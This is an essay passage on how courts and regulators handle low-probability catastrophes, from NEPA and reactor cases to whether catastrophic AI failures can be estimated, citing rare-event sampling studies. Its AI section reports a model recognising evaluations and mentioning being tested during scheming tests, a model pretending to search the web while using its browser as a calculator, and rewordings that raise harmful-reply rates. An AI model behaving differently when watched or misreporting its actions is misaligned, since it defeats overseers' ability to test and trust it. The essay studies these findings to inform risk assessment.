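For a new technology, there may be no past events to count. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California experiment with bacteria that normally help frost form on leaves. Scientists had removed the gene responsible and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on a potato field to see whether they would displace the ordinary kind and protect the crop. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism.

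In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), opponents argued that the NIH had not properly assessed what would happen if the bacteria spread. The D.C. Circuit agreed and upheld an order against the experiment. The NIH had stated little more than that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. It had not examined what the surviving bacteria might do.

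The judges held that the NIH had to address the possible effects of dispersal before it could conclude that a full impact statement was unnecessary. They did not estimate the danger themselves or ask the opponents to. They also lifted a wider ban on approving other releases. The tests went ahead in 1987 after further review, and nobody reported any environmental harm. The lack of reported harm does not undermine the court's demand for reasons, because the NIH had not given adequate ones when it approved the experiment.

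### Colliders and Johnson's proposal

The suits over particle colliders did not get nearly as far, and no court examined the safety studies. Walter Wagner, who feared that the Brookhaven collider could create matter that would consume the Earth, sued in 1999 and 2000 without success. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the machine and did not control it, so there was no major federal action for NEPA to cover. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue.

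Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that a gap in American law usually leaves an agency to decide for itself whether the risk of an experiment it wants to run is acceptable. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless it has agreed to them. One statute allows claims for damages, but only after the harm, when there may be nobody left to collect them. The statute also protects agencies' policy choices from these claims.

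Johnson contrasts the standard that regulators apply to private companies with the one applied to Brookhaven's collider. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Before the collider started in 2000, one of its risk models showed only that the chance of creating a dangerous particle was no more than one in 10,000, and the report commissioned by the laboratory described that margin as comfortable. If that limit were the actual chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be over 700,000 lives. But it was an upper limit from one model, and other arguments gave much lower figures.

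Johnson wants judges to hear such cases without deferring to the agency. A judge cannot redo the physics, but Johnson's earlier article on the Geneva collider, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), proposed that a court could examine how the experts reached their answer. The court could ask whether the theory behind the safety argument had changed over time, whether the work could contain mistakes, and whether the assessors had a professional stake in the result or worked where dissenting could harm them.

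In the Brookhaven case, a judge could learn this way that the laboratory chose the people who wrote the report, and that a second version changed the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The judge could also learn that by 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. A court could understand all of this and reasonably ask for an independent review, even though none of it makes a disaster likely.

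### The federal rule on missing information

American agencies worked under written instructions for this situation for nearly half a century. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a regulation for impact statements that lacked important information. If the information was unobtainable or too expensive to get, the agency had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. One example in the council's guidance was a power station whose cooling system might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency had to consider the loss of the whole fishery as well as milder, more likely outcomes.

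Agencies complained that this led to endless speculation, and in 1986 the council replaced it. Under the new version, an agency first had to state that the information was missing. If the information was essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. Otherwise it had to do four things:

1. say what was incomplete or unavailable;
2. explain why it mattered;
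3. summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist; and
4. evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule included catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided the analysis had credible scientific support, avoided pure conjecture and stayed within the rule of reason. It replaced the frequency test with one based on evidence. The Aso eruption would easily pass, because geologists have mapped the effects of the last one. An attack on a cask would also pass, because engineers can test casks and model releases. It is less clear whether the collider scenarios would pass, because physicists disagreed about whether the dangerous particles could exist.

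The rule had less force in nuclear cases than its wording suggests. In 1989 the Third Circuit held that the council's rules did not bind an agency that had not adopted them, and the NRC had declined to adopt the worst-case requirement. The Ninth Circuit still used the 1986 version of the rule in 2006 to explain why the NRC could study an attack without describing the worst one imaginable.

The council repealed all its NEPA regulations in 2025, after a presidential order and a court opinion that it had no power to issue binding ones. Part of the rule survives in a 2023 amendment to the statute, under which agencies need not do new research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable. The statute also still contains the clause about unquantified values that Scirica cited. But no general regulation now requires agencies to consider low-probability catastrophes,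 so an objector has to argue from the statute, past cases and each agency's own procedures.

### Deciding without a number

The Limerick majority and the 2018 Hiroshima decision both came close to treating an unknown probability as zero. This is the easiest response, and it spares an agency from analysing threats it may be unable to influence. But an unknown probability could be one in a thousand a year or one in a billion. If the accident would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Treating the probability as zero assumes the most favourable value without evidence. It also gives an agency a reason not to develop better methods, since calculating the probability could oblige it to do more work.

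Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the consequences are assessed anyway, so the public at least learns what could happen. The main weakness is that readers see a frightening result without knowing how seriously to take it. They may demand expensive protection against something that will never occur, and an objector can always describe another catastrophe. Requiring credible evidence limits the number of scenarios, but readers still don't know how much weight to give the ones that remain.

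An agency that cannot calculate an event's probability can often calculate how high it would have to be to change the agency's decision. Suppose a $10 million barrier would prevent 1,000 deaths in a successful attack. If each death prevented is valued at $6 million, the barrier is worth building when the chance of such an attack over the plant's life exceeds one in 600. Officials may not know the probability, but they can discuss whether it is plausibly above or below that figure. If the barrier cost $10,000, the threshold would be one in 600,000, which would leave much less room for disagreement.

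A judge can examine the process, as the court did in *Heckler* and as Johnson recommends, without a probability or expert knowledge. This can also catch the kind of flaw that makes a calculated probability unreliable. However, knowing whether the assessors were biased or careful does not establish whether their answer is right. Nearly everyone qualified to assess a collider works in physics and has some interest in new experiments, so a strict judge could block almost anything, while a lenient one could approve any well-written report. Even a good process review does not give the public an estimate of the harm.

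The choice should depend on which information is missing. Experts can model the damage from a volcano or an attack on stored fuel, so an agency has little excuse for leaving it out of its review. For a collider, everyone agrees on how bad the feared outcome would be, and a study of the consequences would add nothing. The dispute is about whether the outcome can happen at all, so a judge does better to ask who checked the safety argument and whether they were free to reject it.

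## When can a severe accident safely be left to a later stage of review?

A regulator that postpones reviewing a severe accident, instead of excluding it from review, accepts that somebody should study it. Whether the delay is safe depends on what the builder and the government do in the meantime.

### What waiting gains and costs

Early in a project there may be no design to study. The composite plant that OPG assessed for Darlington in 2009 would have produced up to 4,800 megawatts. The company now plans up to four BWRX-300s, a later and smaller design, which would produce about 1,200 megawatts in total. Engineers would have analysed reactors that nobody built if the review panel had insisted on complete severe-accident studies in 2011.

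The usual objection is that once a company has spent billions, officials will feel pressure to approve. But spending can change the answer even when nobody gives in to pressure. Suppose a plant costs $8 billion to build, its electricity is worth $10 billion after running costs, and a study puts the expected harm from accidents at $3 billion. (That is far more than any calculation for a real reactor would give, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

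- Before construction, the net benefit is 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, so the government should refuse.
- After construction, it is 10 − 3 = 7, so the government should approve.

The $8 billion cannot be recovered, so a rational official has to ignore it. Because the study was deferred until after that money was spent, a project that was not worth starting is now worth finishing.

A fixed safety standard avoids this problem because the official compares the plant only with the standard. A reactor that would release too much radioactivity fails, regardless of its cost or the value of its electricity. This is a good reason to defer only questions for which a standard already exists, as Justice Russell did for accidents confined to Darlington's new reactors.

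### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers were at best noncommittal, but the Commission gave the company a provisional construction permit that August. Three labour unions objected.

After long hearings, the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It conceded that nobody had established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release. It expected research to settle this before the reactor started, and said it would apply a stricter test then.

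An appeals court held that the AEC had to make the full safety finding before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan, for the majority, reasoned that reactor technology was changing so fast that problems that looked impossible to solve might be solved during construction. Before the reactor could run, the company would have to file a full hazards report, the advisers would have to report publicly, and the unions could demand a hearing and then go to court. The operators would also have to raise the power in steps, with a public hearing at each. The company was building at its own risk, and everyone agreed that the AEC could not lawfully consider the investment when it decided on the operating licence.

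Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this unrealistic. He wrote that after millions had been spent, momentum would favor the applicant, and that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had complained of the opposite danger, that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress left that risk with the companies.

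The majority answered Douglas that a court cannot assume an agency will break the law. That is a sensible rule for judges, but it is weak evidence about how officials behave. When a safety case is borderline, an official who wants to save an expensive plant can justify approval as a matter of judgment without mentioning the money. Eleven years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1972) took the danger more seriously. In a dispute over whether construction should continue during an environmental review, it told the AEC to examine whether further spending might influence the review's outcome. The judges called this "a paramount consideration", although they also noted that the builder was proceeding at its own financial risk.

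The reactor, Fermi 1, started in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt. The builders had added the zirconium late in construction as a safety measure, so even a perfect study of the 1956 design would have missed it. The accident therefore doesn't prove that Douglas was right, although it is often cited as proof. The later reviews, which were supposed to be better informed, missed the hazard too. The AEC could still refuse to let the plant continue, and it declined to extend the licence in 1972, but by then the reactor had done very little useful work.

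### Kalkar

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first of several partial permits for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A farmer who owned land within a mile of it sued. The constitutional court had to decide whether parliament should have set more definite criteria for such reactors, instead of requiring every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology.

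The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the law. The judges allowed parliament to put off examining the wider consequences of breeder technology, including its waste, because Kalkar was only a prototype and a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. But if the dangers later came to look probable, the legislature would have to act again. The American ruling had relied on the regulator alone to reconsider the risks.

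The judges also accepted a "residual risk". They held that Parliament did not have to demand absolute certainty, and that citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason". Rybski, who has traced the idea through German case law, finds that the court has applied it consistently since. The court gave no figure for this risk, but held that the accepted probability must be lower when the possible harm is greater. A fixed cut-off does not make this adjustment. A residual risk also differs from a deferred one, because once officials classify an accident as residual, they need not review it later.

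Kalkar then had the kind of second review that Douglas thought unlikely to matter. A parliamentary commission examined whether the reactor should start, and the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) gives separate majority and minority recommendations. Construction finished in 1985. By then North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party had turned against nuclear power, and the project never obtained its start-up permit, according to the official history, *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. The project ended in March 1991, after about seven billion marks had been spent.

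So a government can refuse a finished plant. The history gives less reason to expect that a safety review would stop one, because the refusal came from a change in politics and would probably have come whatever the results of the accident studies. Society had also paid for a whole reactor before deciding that it did not want one.

### The Gulf of Mexico

American officials reviewed offshore drilling in stages, from broad plans for the whole Gulf down to single wells. In 2007 the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed and regulated drilling, wrote an environmental statement for a series of lease sales. The agency treated a very large blowout as unlikely and put the most likely size of a large spill at about 4,600 barrels.

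Two years later BP submitted its exploration plan for the Macondo well. The agency had 30 days to decide. It approved the plan under a "categorical exclusion", which exempts a class of decisions from separate environmental study, on the understanding that the earlier reviews had covered the subject. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 people. The government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, roughly a thousand times the spill considered in the 2007 statement. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the agency had done no meaningful environmental review of the well.

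The agency never asked what a blowout on that scale would do, and reviewers at each stage had a respectable reason to leave that work to the other. Reviewers at the broad stage could not know the details of every well, and the officials who approved the well could point to a broad review several volumes long. The project's momentum explains very little of this, because BP had paid about $34 million for the lease but had not started drilling, so a refusal would have been cheap by the industry's standards.

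### Open findings at Hinkley Point C

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation kept better track of the questions it deferred. When it assessed the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, it identified 31 "issues" that the designers had to resolve before approval. It recorded less urgent questions as "findings" for the future operator, each with a milestone, such as the first concrete pour or the arrival of fuel, by which it should be answered.

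Becker's counts add up to 72 findings on severe accidents, containment and the probabilistic analysis alone. The number doesn't measure danger, because one finding may concern a missing document and another may require work that changes the design. But a list with deadlines makes it much harder to lose track of a question between stages.

The regulator set these deadlines for its own decisions, however, and they came too late to help the minister decide whether to consult Ireland.

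### What happened to Darlington's deferred studies

The Darlington panel had asked for two accident studies before construction. One was to cover the common-cause accident involving the old and new reactors, over which the Canadian judges disagreed. The other was to check that a severe accident at whichever reactor Ontario chose would have off-site effects no worse than those the panel had considered.

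The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) decided in April 2024 that the BWRX-300 did not need a new environmental assessment, and on 4 April 2025 it licensed Ontario Power Generation (OPG) to build the first one. The CNSC held six days of public hearings and considered submissions from 85 intervenors, according to its *Record of Decision* (2025). OPG had done the accident analysis, and CNSC staff had reviewed it.

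More was known at the later stage. OPG said the standard design was 95 per cent complete, whereas regulators elsewhere typically license construction at about 30 per cent. Its preliminary calculation put the frequency of a large release at about 7 per cent of the Canadian safety goal of one in a million a year, or about one in 14 million a year.

But the severe-accident analysis was not finished. The staff found that OPG still had to supply more information to comply with three CNSC regulatory documents. The CNSC required this information before the first of three hold points, the one OPG must clear before it lays the reactor building's foundation. Part of the analysis was therefore deferred again, this time until after licensing. The commissioners also delegated the decision to lift the hold points to a single senior official. The staff must report progress at public meetings, but objectors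 get no new hearing before the official decides.

Intervenors did raise the danger from the four existing reactors next door. OPG replied that it had considered an accident there as a hazard to the new plant, but that it "was screened out due to very low probability". The staff agreed. So at the next stage, another probability cut-off excluded the accident that the CNSC's panel had thought worth studying, at least as a hazard to the new plant. The exchange contains no estimate of harm. The panel's question was also broader, covering the combined effect on people nearby if one event damaged old and new reactors together. The CNSC has not dropped the subject completely, because for the operating licence OPG will have to show that a release from the old station would not harm workers in the new control room.

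The study of off-site effects had the clearest deadline, because the panel wanted it "prior to construction" and the federal government had accepted that recommendation without reservation. In August 2026, 16 months after the licence, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Status of joint review panel's recommendations to date* still marked it "Open". OPG may have done some of the work by then, since its list of commitments, dated November 2025 and included in Ontario Power Generation's *Undertaking JT4.1* (2026), has a new section for what it had submitted under that heading. Still, the CNSC had licensed construction without first declaring the question answered.

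Other deadlines also moved. The panel wanted OPG to arrange on-site storage for all used fuel and other radioactive waste before construction, in case no permanent solution was found. OPG's list now makes this due with the application to operate. The change is defensible because the construction licence allows no fuel on the site, but by then the reactor will be built, and the only choices will be to accept the waste or give up the plant.

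The CNSC also marks some recommendations as "closed" without saying whether they were carried out. The panel asked Ontario to keep its emergency zones under review, because a severe accident might reach beyond the 10 kilometres that OPG had evaluated. It also asked the local municipality to make sure that new development did not make evacuation harder. The CNSC marks both as closed and notes only that the panel had directed them to others.

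The public had good access to the hearing but poorer access to the safety analysis. The CNSC offered 11 groups and individuals about C$192,000 to take part, and streamed the sessions. OPG's preliminary safety report is public, but its detailed hazard results and the summary of its probabilistic assessment are confidential, so intervenors could ask about the neighbouring reactors but could not read the full analysis supporting the answers.

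### Four conditions

These histories suggest four conditions for leaving a severe accident until later.

| | Is the danger absent until the later review? | Can the later body refuse? | Must it answer the deferred question? | Is refusal affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, the plant is built |
| Kalkar | Yes | Yes, and the permit never came | Yes | No, but it happened |
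| Macondo well | No, drilling came next | Yes, within 30 days | No | Yes |
| Hinkley Point C | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed findings | Less so at each milestone |
| Darlington, new reactors | Yes | Yes | Only in part | At the first hold point, mostly |

The first condition is the easiest to meet for a reactor, which cannot have a nuclear accident without fuel. It is not met for an oil well, because the last environmental decision came before the drilling that could cause the blowout.

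The later body must have the legal power to refuse a project on the specific grounds that were deferred, not only on other grounds. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission can reject a reactor that misses its safety goals, but it told intervenors that energy policy belongs to Ontario and that it has no economic mandate. If the deferred question is whether to accept up to eight reactors on one site, which Justice Russell wanted politicians to answer, a safety regulator is the wrong body to decide it.

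The two extreme cases suggest that the third condition matters most. Refusal at Macondo would have cost little, but nobody asked the question. The Kalkar plant never ran, even though refusing it was enormously expensive. To meet this condition, the first regulator should write the question down and name who must answer it, by when, and where the public can read the answer. It should also say whether the later body may dismiss the accident as improbable. If it may, the first regulator has in effect excluded the accident and should defend its decision as an exclusion.

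The potential cost of delaying a severe-accident study depends on how much work is done before it. OPG forecasts C$7.7 billion for the first reactor and the shared site works, including interest and contingency. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the study would stop the project, leaving it until OPG had spent the whole sum would mean an expected loss of C$77 million, so it would be worth paying a good deal to have the answer first. Doing the study at a hold point before the foundation is built would protect most of that money, which makes this a much better time for it than the operating-licence stage. OPG's C$167 million decommissioning guarantee would help to clear the site if the project stopped, but it is only about 2 per cent of the forecast cost.

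Planners can split the analysis of most severe accidents between the stages. The number of people downwind and the roads out of town depend on the site, so planners can study them before anyone has chosen a reactor. They can use a deliberately pessimistic figure for the release that covers every design under consideration, as OPG did for the plant's other features in 2009. At the later stage, they can check whether the chosen reactor's release stays within that figure. If it doesn't, the approval that relied on the figure should be suspended until the people who gave it have reconsidered it.

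## Can a catastrophic AI failure be shown to fall below a probability cut-off?

A developer that wanted a regulator to screen out a catastrophic AI failure would have to show, like a reactor's owner, that the failure's annual frequency is below the cut-off. But AI developers have no records of past catastrophes from which to estimate that frequency.

The developer would first have to define the failure, for example as a model helping someone to make a weapon that kills thousands of people. It would then have to add up the probabilities of every route to that outcome, and decide whether the cut-off applies to each copy of the model or to the whole service. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which is about 900 billion a year. If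 any reply could start a catastrophe, and a cut-off of one in a million a year covered the whole service, the chance per reply would have to be below about one in a billion billion. A cut-off for each copy would be far easier to meet, but the public would be exposed to all the copies together.

### Three million years without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability r in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − r)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

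(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on counting records in databases, derives the version for 90 per cent confidence, 2.3/n. The rule works well for common events. If 1 per cent of records matched a search, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no match about once in 23,000 tries.

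Under the rule, a developer needs about three million system-years without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million years, as the nuclear industry would for its reactors. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million system-years.

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make an argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA discussed programs on which lives depend. Under American guidance for airliners, one of the standards that Zamalloa-Chion collected, the probability of a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft should be below one in a billion per flight hour. Testing a program to that level would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

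Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Confirming that the versions failed independently would take an equally long test. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions written by different programmers and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

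Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone whose only evidence about a program is its failure-free record should give it only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After T years without a failure, the chance of running another t years without one is T/(T + t). A program with a clean record of ten years therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of failing in the next year. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require a clean record of about a million years.

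The 1993 papers established only that testing could not show such software to be that safe, not that it was dangerous. Aviation regulators still approve it, relying largely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code. That evidence is harder to get for a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, because engineers train it on enormous quantities of text instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as they would a program.

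### Why a million copies are not a million trials

An AI developer can seemingly avoid this problem easily by running three million copies of a model for one year, which gives three million system-years.

This works for some failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. If the test requests resemble those in real use, each reply is close to an independent trial.

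But the copies have identical weights, so they share any flaw. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a flaw that would make every copy fail in a situation that arises once in 50 years on average, such as a particular kind of war. That situation has about a 2 per cent chance of arising during the test year. If it doesn't arise, all three million copies pass, whether or not the flaw is there. The test lowers the chance of a flaw only from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent, and the frequency of the failure is still about 2 in 10,000 a year. The rule of three, applied to the number of copies, would have put it below one in a million.

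For a failure like this, a year with three million copies counts as one trial, because the copies can fail together, as Fukushima's backup generators did when the tsunami hit.

Models also do not stay in use for long. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from four successive models that the company had in service between August 2025 and March 2026. Each new model has different weights, so its count of failure-free years restarts at zero unless the developer can show that it is at least as safe as the last one.

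### The unknown tail

A developer without a long clean record might extrapolate from smaller failures to larger ones. This requires knowing the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rarest and most harmful outcomes.

Suppose a regulator has five years of records for some type of AI system. Failures that killed at least one person happened about ten times a year, failures that killed at least ten happened about once a year, and none killed 100 or more. The table gives two invented distributions that fit these records. In both, failures with at least x deaths happen 10/x times a year for x up to 100. Above 100, the frequency falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every further 100 deaths in the thin-tailed distribution, but continues to follow 10/x in the fat-tailed one.

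| Deaths, at least | Thin tail, per year | Fat tail, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 10^44 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Effectively zero | 1 in 100,000 |

Both distributions give the five years of records exactly the same probability, so no statistical test on those records can distinguish between them. But a cut-off of one in a million a year would exclude failures with more than about 1,250 deaths under the thin-tailed distribution, and only those with more than ten million deaths under the fat-tailed one.

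Under the fat tail, failures larger than any on record would also account for about 80 per cent of expected deaths, compared with 30 per cent under the thin tail, even if deaths are capped at the world's population of eight billion. Phillips-Robins gives fat tails as one reason why officials should not rely on numbers alone when they assess catastrophic risks.

A reactor core holds a known quantity of radioactive material, which limits the possible release. AI systems have no agreed limit of that kind. The real incident records for AI are also poorer than the invented ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, describes existing incident databases as voluntary and unrepresentative, and lists identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem.

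People who want to misuse a model make the probability of rare failures still harder to estimate, because they search for whatever the developer failed to test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a request changes the chance of a harmful reply. They had an AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of replying harmfully. With the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19 per cent. A developer who had tested only the original question would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000, and an attacker would have needed only a few minutes to find it.

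Behaviour may also differ between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests and misclassified about 5 per cent of real conversations as tests. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. The rule of three assumes that trials resemble real use, but this model could tell them apart. This does not prove that it hid anything dangerous.

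### Estimating rare replies

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how often a model gives a particular kind of bad reply. So many people use these models that, as Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, behaviour that is almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after release. But according to Liu and colleagues, reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by direct sampling takes about a million replies to a single request.

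Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the results of large tests from small ones. Most of them worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect some hundreds of requests of one kind, such as attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. For each request, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful reply. It is often tiny but rarely zero.
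3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend the line to predict the highest p among a much larger number of requests.

They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes little computation, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways.

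The risk estimates depended heavily on the shape of the assumed curve. The researchers underestimated the worst request's risk 72 per cent of the time when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, and 34 per cent of the time when they fitted a line to the top ten. Judge Lam had made a similar point about the curve fitted to the F-16 crash data in Utah.

The longest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. Starting from a test of a million requests, that would reach a billion requests, or about ten hours of ChatGPT's traffic. The forecasts also depend on future requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests, so they do not cover attackers who adapt.

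Angell and colleagues used a different technique, importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to misbehave, then weighted its replies to correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's probability of a harmful reply is 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20,000. A few hundred samples from the altered model are enough to estimate it.

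On 313 harmful requests, this matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The same experiments showed that testing one reply per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they took 10,000 replies to each request.

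Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel from the unaltered model. At intervals they pause, copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller share of the original probability, so the estimate is correct on average however badly the researchers choose which replies to copy, though a bad choice makes it less precise. But the estimate still applies to only one fixed request.

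In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested such methods on very small models, with one, two or four layers (large commercial models have dozens). The event was only that the model picked a particular word or word fragment, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods often failed to find any input that caused the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method usually overestimated the probability. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, which seems right, since an estimate of zero would pass any cut-off.

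OpenAI's study is the closest to real conditions. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement before its release. They measured how often 20 types of misbehaviour appeared in the replacements and compared those rates with the rates in real use after the release. For types whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. They also compared their method with a test made of deliberately difficult requests. On the types that both covered, their method was right 92 per cent of the time and the test 54 per cent.

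The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was 21-fold. The predicted rate of the model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can reduce. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

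Sample size is a harder limit. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent. At ChatGPT's scale, such a failure would happen more than twice a day, even if the average conversation had 100 messages.

For requests like those in the test, all these methods can put a rough upper limit on how often a model gives a reply specified in advance. They depend on a judge, usually another AI model, to recognise the harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system with bad aims could cause harm that the judge does not notice. The methods also measure replies, which are only one step towards a catastrophe.

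### From a bad reply to a catastrophe

Probabilistic risk assessment connects such steps. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt it from nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but a modern AI system does not divide into parts this way. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

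Their framework therefore relies on structured judgment. Assessors review a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace paths from each to harm. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each about a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions.

Assessors cannot tell from bands this wide whether a risk is below a cut-off. Suppose a path has four steps, and they put the yearly chance of the first step and the conditional probability of each later step between one in 100 and one in 10. The frequency of the whole path is then between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 a year, a range that includes the cut-off of one in a million. The method is more useful for finding unexamined paths, which is also what Becker valued in reactor assessments.

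Wisakanto and colleagues consider mathematical proof the most dependable kind of assurance. A proof would remove the need for millions of trials, but someone would have to define the catastrophe and the world in which the system operates precisely enough to prove that the catastrophe cannot happen.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and produced actual figures. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each one, the researchers multiplied four quantities:

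expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI doubled all four, the harm would rise 16-fold, although none of the changes would look dramatic by itself.

Nine security experts estimated these quantities for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave ranges for AI systems at several skill levels, as measured by two standard hacking tests, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts. AI with late-2025 capabilities increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

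Human and artificial experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how reliable the artificial experts were. On average, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times theirs. Neither group's estimates have been checked against real losses, so the human ones could be less accurate.

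Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models omit new kinds of attack and most of what defenders might do in response, and they assume attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. The experts gave ranges for average harm, and the researchers accept that extreme losses, which could make up much of that average, are hard to judge by intuition. A regulator applying a cut-off would need to know how often those extreme losses occur.

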